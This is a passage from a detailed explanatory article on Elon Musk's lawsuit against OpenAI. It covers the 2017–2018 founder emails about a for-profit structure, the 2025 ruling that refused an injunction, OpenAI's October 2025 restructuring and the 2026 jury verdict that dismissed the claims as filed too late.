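Brockman argued that night for expanding OpenAI to 900 people by the end of 2020. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and to keep it OpenAI had to "try our best to remain a non-profit", put more effort into safety and refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". "Try our best" is a weaker promise than the one Musk's lawyers describe. Brockman also told Musk that there was an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments", and that Altman was working on another fundraising structure.

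Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested instead that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which he considered the most promising option. He told Musk that a "for-profit pivot" would probably attract investors but distract OpenAI from research and expose it to their pressure. Musk forwarded the email on 1 February with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right". In its counterclaims, OpenAI applies the phrase "for-profit pivot" to the Tesla merger, although Karpathy had used it for the option he liked less. Musk's lawyers say that he "briefly toyed" with the Tesla idea before he sent his "final straw" message, but the exhibit they cite is from more than four months after that message.

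A merger would have put OpenAI under Tesla's control. Sutskever and Brockman had already worried in their September letter about buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. OpenAI says its staff also did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board on about 20 February. OpenAI says that at a farewell meeting he encouraged the staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions, and told them he would work on AI at Tesla.

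### After Musk left

Musk kept receiving news of OpenAI's plans. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was thinking of letting large companies invest for a return capped at 50 times their money. Musk's lawyers cite her email as evidence that the others had been preparing the capped-profit company without his knowledge, since such a plan would normally take months. The email is also evidence that Musk knew about the plan a year before the company launched. In April Altman sent him the draft of OpenAI's Charter, which promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and Musk replied, "Sounds fine".

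On 26 December Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He also said that humanity's future was now in the hands of a man whose name OpenAI blacked out. The name appears as "Demis" in the trial exhibit listed by The Tech Emails Files, an online collection of such documents.

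OpenAI's eventual answer, set out in Altman's draft announcement of March 2019, was that the nonprofit's board would control the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Musk's only recorded response was to ask Altman to be explicit that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". His lawyers see "evident displeasure" in this, but it reads at least as easily as a request to correct the press, since he sent it with a Bloomberg story that called him a co-founder.

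Musk objected openly on 23 October 2022, after reading that investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion. "This is a bait and switch," he texted Altman, adding that he had provided almost all the "seed" and "A" funding and most of the "B round". These terms refer to rounds of investment in a start-up, but Musk had donated the money. Altman sent Zilis the text and asked for her advice, and she recalled that Musk had declined an offer of stock. That evening Altman replied to Musk that "this feels bad", that the offer of equity still stood, and that he had seen no alternative given the capital OpenAI needed. He added that the capped-profit structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety" and that he had no equity himself.

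### OpenAI's reading and Musk's answer

In its account, published on 13 December 2024, OpenAI argued that Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, had demanded majority equity and "absolute control", and had left when he did not get them. The company said that Musk, who now owned a competitor, was asking a court to stop it from doing what he had once wanted.

The messages support most of this, but "absolute control" is Sutskever and Brockman's description, and under Musk's own plan his share would have fallen to a quarter. OpenAI also says it "rejected" his terms, but Sutskever and Brockman had asked for all four to meet that same day to work through their concerns, and Musk withdrew the offer.

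Musk's lawyers gave their fullest answer in a later court filing, which OpenAI quoted in January 2026 in order to rebut it. They acknowledged that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm, but said Musk had demanded that any such company serve the nonprofit's mission and had wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The quotation comes from notes of a September 2017 call, which support his case less than the extract does. Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a "B-corp or C-corp" that would still be essentially philanthropic. (A B-corp here means a public benefit corporation.) He also said he "would not shut down the non-profit". OpenAI claims that this is the "exact structure" it has today. That overstates the similarity, because the nonprofit now controls the company and nothing in the published notes gives it that role.

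The lawyers' account of what happened after September is better supported, because OpenAI had to hand over Brockman's private notes during the lawsuit. The lawyers did not have these notes when they filed the motion. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", and that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

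OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why they should *not* give Musk the commitment he wanted, and that they never gave it. The surrounding lines support this, because Brockman went on to draft a more guarded statement about seeing how fundraising went. However, Fortune reports that he and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that day that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If they did, they had already made the commitment Brockman was arguing against, and the note is close to an admission. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered the note together with Zilis's email of 22 September when she let the fraud claims go to trial.

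## Why did the judge refuse the injunction, and what happened afterwards?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion in early February 2025 and refused all four requests on 4 March. Two failed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring those claims, and the request about investors failed mainly for lack of evidence. Only the charity claim came close to succeeding, and she offered Musk an early trial on it.

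### The alleged edict to investors

When competitors agree to cut off a rival, American courts can presume that the agreement is harmful without studying the market. To get that presumption, the plaintiffs needed to show a "horizontal" agreement, one between firms at the same level of business. Musk's lawyers alleged two in the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. The first was between OpenAI and Microsoft, which had put about $750 million into the October 2024 funding round. The second was among the investors, in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke boycott, where one dominant firm presses its suppliers, here the suppliers of capital, to agree among themselves to shun its rival. The lawyers inferred this agreement from the investors' incentives, arguing that no investor would give up the chance to back xAI unless the others did too.

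This was a theory about why investors might have agreed, but the plaintiffs had very little evidence that they had. They relied on three articles, from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. A judge may consider hearsay at this stage, but Gonzalez Rogers gave the articles little weight and noted that even they mentioned Microsoft only in passing. xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from any investor. With its reply brief, it submitted statements that the condition was "common knowledge" in the investment community, and one from its chief financial officer, who said an OpenAI investor had refused to fund xAI because of the condition. The judge disregarded these statements as late and added that they would not have changed the result.

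At the hearing, xAI's lawyers urged OpenAI to produce a sworn statement from Altman, and it did. Altman denied that OpenAI had made investment conditional on avoiding competitors. He said OpenAI had told certain investors, who were to have ongoing access to confidential information, that it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers argued that such a rule helps competition, because a young company can make better use of its investors' expertise if it can trust them with its secrets. xAI did not rebut this.

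The difference between losing an allocation and losing information matters in law, but the threat of losing information might deter an investor committing hundreds of millions of dollars almost as well. The judge did not decide whose account was true, and called it "debatable" who would eventually win on this claim.

xAI also failed to show irreparable harm. It had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. Musk personally had no standing at all, since any injury was to xAI, and his lawyers confirmed that they were not asking the court to treat him and the company as one.

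### Shared directors and self-dealing

The claim about shared directors came too late, because Hoffman and Templeton had both left OpenAI's board by July 2024 and the plaintiffs first made the claim that November. Musk's lawyers relied on *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant does not automatically end a case by stopping the conduct, since he could resume it once the case was dismissed. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California answered in her order that this rule preserves a case that was sound when the plaintiff filed it, but can't supply an injury that had already ended.

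The plaintiffs therefore had to show that a new board overlap was imminent. They cited interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board, but the judge found this insufficient. She dismissed the claim without deciding whether a non-voting observer like Templeton counts as a director. Musk's lawyers had found no precedent on that question.

The plaintiffs listed nine transactions or plans as self-dealing, including a $51 million chip contract with Rain AI and a proposed purchase of electricity from Helion Energy. They said Altman had a stake in both companies. In California, only the attorney general, someone the attorney general authorises, the charity itself, or one of its members, directors or officers can sue over a charity's self-dealing. Musk had left OpenAI years earlier, and Zilis months earlier. Their lawyers argued that they could still sue because the statute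 requires that the plaintiff "was a member at the time of the transaction" and does not explicitly require current membership.

The judge held that past membership did not entitle Musk and Zilis to sue. They had also asked the attorney general to authorise them to do so, but he had not replied. She dismissed this claim too, without examining any of Altman's deals.

### Could Musk's donations have created a trust?

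The defendants did not dispute that Musk had given more than $44 million, but he had not signed a gift agreement. Under California law, he had two ways to enforce conditions on the money.

The two possibilities were a conditional gift and a charitable trust. A conditional gift works like a contract. A recipient who breaks the condition can lose the gift, but only if the donor expressly provided for that in the document making the gift. A charitable trust needs no forfeiture clause. It arises when someone hands over property, including cash, and shows an intention that the recipient hold it for a charitable purpose. Where a gift could be read either way, courts prefer to find a trust.

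Musk's lawyers wrote that his contributions were "in no material way different" from the gift in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). In that case, a donor had given $1 million for a professorship at UCLA's medical school, on condition that the holder do a particular kind of research. A California appeals court allowed the donor to sue, treating the gift as a contract with a condition. It said it would also have let the donor sue if the gift had created a trust. But UCLA had accepted a defined gift along with the donor's stated conditions, while Musk had to assemble his conditions from several years of correspondence.

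Gonzalez Rogers listed seven email exchanges that he had offered as proof:

- Altman's founding plan of June 2015, with Musk's "Agree on all";
- Musk's congratulations to the founders in December 2015, in which he wrote that they were "outmanned and outgunned" but had "right on our side";
- his February 2016 email about DeepMind and recruitment;
- Brockman's March 2016 account of OpenAI's aims, which Musk approved;
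- Musk's April 2016 statement that no one company or person should control AI;
- Zilis's August 2017 notes on the for-profit talks, with Musk's annoyed reply;
- the "final straw" exchange of September 2017.

The judge also cited Musk's posts on X from 2023 and 2024. These are weak evidence of the terms of his donations, because he wrote them after the last one.

Most of the emails express a shared purpose and do not set terms for a gift. The September 2017 message is much closer to a condition, because Musk wrote that he would stop paying unless the others made a commitment. His lawyers therefore argued that he had shown the necessary intent "no later than" that date. But by their own figures, he gave only about $10.3 million in cash afterwards, less than a quarter of the total. For the rest, he had to rely on the more general language of 2015 and 2016.

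### "Highly suggestive", but a "toss-up"

The judge rejected the defendants' position that there was no evidence they had solicited Musk's money subject to these commitments. She wrote that the emails conveyed altruistic motives and included reassurances from Altman and Brockman when they saw that Musk was upset. She called the emails "highly suggestive", but they did not by themselves show that Musk would probably win, and she considered it debatable whether they amounted to a contract or a trust.

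She also weighed evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, citing exhibit 16 to his own complaint without quoting it. The emails she cited are numbered in date order, and this one comes after those of September 2017, so it is most likely the early 2018 exchange in which Musk endorsed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. On balance, she found his likelihood of success "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

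She accepted much of the rest of his argument:

- **Standing.** An older statement of American trust law did not let donors enforce the charitable trusts they had created, while a newer one does. She followed the newer approach for the purposes of the motion and refused to dismiss the claim on this ground.
- **Irreparable harm.** Musk's lawyers said that donors to a nonprofit receive tax deductions, so the public helps to pay for what it builds. She agreed that using such money to fund a conversion to a for-profit would cause significant and irreparable harm.
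- **The public interest.** If a transfer to a for-profit put the aims in OpenAI's founding certificate at risk, she wrote, the public would benefit from an injunction.
- **The balance of equities.** Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to enrich themselves through OpenAI. She saw nothing unfair in freezing its corporate form, provided the case moved quickly.

The last three findings all depended on there being a trust. The judge used the certificate to assess the public interest, not as proof of the terms on which Musk had given his money, so he had to rely on the emails to show that a trust existed.

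The judge had found that the hardships would tip towards Musk only if a trust existed, so a toss-up may not have been enough even under the Ninth Circuit's looser test. She did not apply that test separately to this claim.

### The $97.375 billion bid and the early trial

On 10 February 2025, the week after the hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion from a group of buyers for all of OpenAI's assets. The board rejected the offer within days. OpenAI gave the judge the letter, arguing that Musk could not claim that the assets must stay where they were while trying to buy them. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". Gonzalez Rogers said she did not need to consider it, but that it did "undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

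The bid makes it harder to see Musk as a donor who only wanted the charity left alone. It is less relevant to whether his gifts created a trust, which depends on what he and the founders communicated when he made them.

The judge offered a trial in autumn 2025 on the charity claim, and possibly the related contract claims, because of the public interest at stake. She would leave the remaining claims for later. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

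### Counterclaims and a different restructuring

OpenAI countersued in April 2025, alleging that the bid was a sham intended to disrupt its business and fundraising, and that Musk was harassing a competitor he had failed to control.

The following month OpenAI abandoned the plan to remove the company from the nonprofit's control. It completed a different restructuring in October 2025, which turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, removed the caps on investors' returns, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

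The attorneys general of Delaware and California let this go ahead after obtaining commitments from OpenAI. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, a power much like the veto Altman had described to Musk in November 2015.

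The approvals weakened one of Musk's arguments. While seeking the injunction, his lawyers had told the judge that OpenAI might "never obtain" proper approvals and that she should stop the conversion if it lacked them. OpenAI (2026) quoted this argument against him in a filing of 10 April 2026, during a dispute over what remedies he could seek.

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* accepts that the foundation formally controls the company, but describes OpenAI in practice as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". How much control the foundation really has depends largely on whether its directors would use their powers against the interests of a company in which the foundation holds a very large stake.

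### What reached the jury

Musk and xAI filed a second amended complaint in May 2025, without Zilis as a plaintiff. In October, OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) asked the judge to decide four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. One of its arguments was that Musk had sued too late. She refused to rule for OpenAI on that ground, as she had when the defendants raised it in a motion to dismiss, because the two sides disagreed about facts that a jury could weigh.

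The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. A nine-member advisory jury was to decide claims of breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft, aiding the breach of trust, but not fraud. Its verdict would guide the judge, but the decision was hers.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jurors, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). His side pointed to Brockman's $30 billion stake in OpenAI and again raised Altman's outside investments, worth more than $1.65 billion, in companies such as Helion that had since made deals with OpenAI.

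The defendants replied that Musk's donations, which trial coverage put at $38 million, were not specific enough to create a trust. They also said OpenAI had spent the money years earlier, and they pointed to the foundation's stake, by then worth roughly $200 billion. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that the judge repeatedly kept the parties from arguing about AI safety. She called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit AI company of his own.

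### The verdict

On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that any harm occurred before certain cut-off dates. The American Bazaar listed these dates, which correspond to limits of two or three years, counted back from Musk's August 2024 complaint or, for Microsoft, from the amended complaint that added it to the case.

| Claim | Against | Time limit | Cut-off date |
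|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach of trust | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk testified that his understanding of what was happening developed in three phases, the last in about 2022. By his account, the breach was not complete, or he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which his lawyers said had removed the limits on profit. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The Ringer (2026) observed that old emails, tweets and term sheets suggested he had held his complaint years before the cut-offs. His lawyers needed his correspondence to show what the others had promised, but OpenAI could also use it to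 show how early he knew of its plans.

The jury answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), and both concerned timing. It did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether anyone had breached one, so reports that it "cleared" OpenAI of the alleged breach are misleading. It also did not reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", in which the company accused Musk of trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

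Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims as untimely, including the one against Microsoft. She said a short written ruling would follow. She had already begun hearing evidence on remedies without the jury present. Musk's damages expert, who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury was ready.

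Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "a substantive one" and said the jury had found that Musk was holding his claims back as a weapon against a competitor. Both men overstated their case. The jurors had to judge when the alleged harm occurred and what Musk knew, so they decided more than a date, but the limitations questions did not require them to decide why he had waited.

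Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for this finding. The Ninth Circuit is not known to have ruled as of December 2026.
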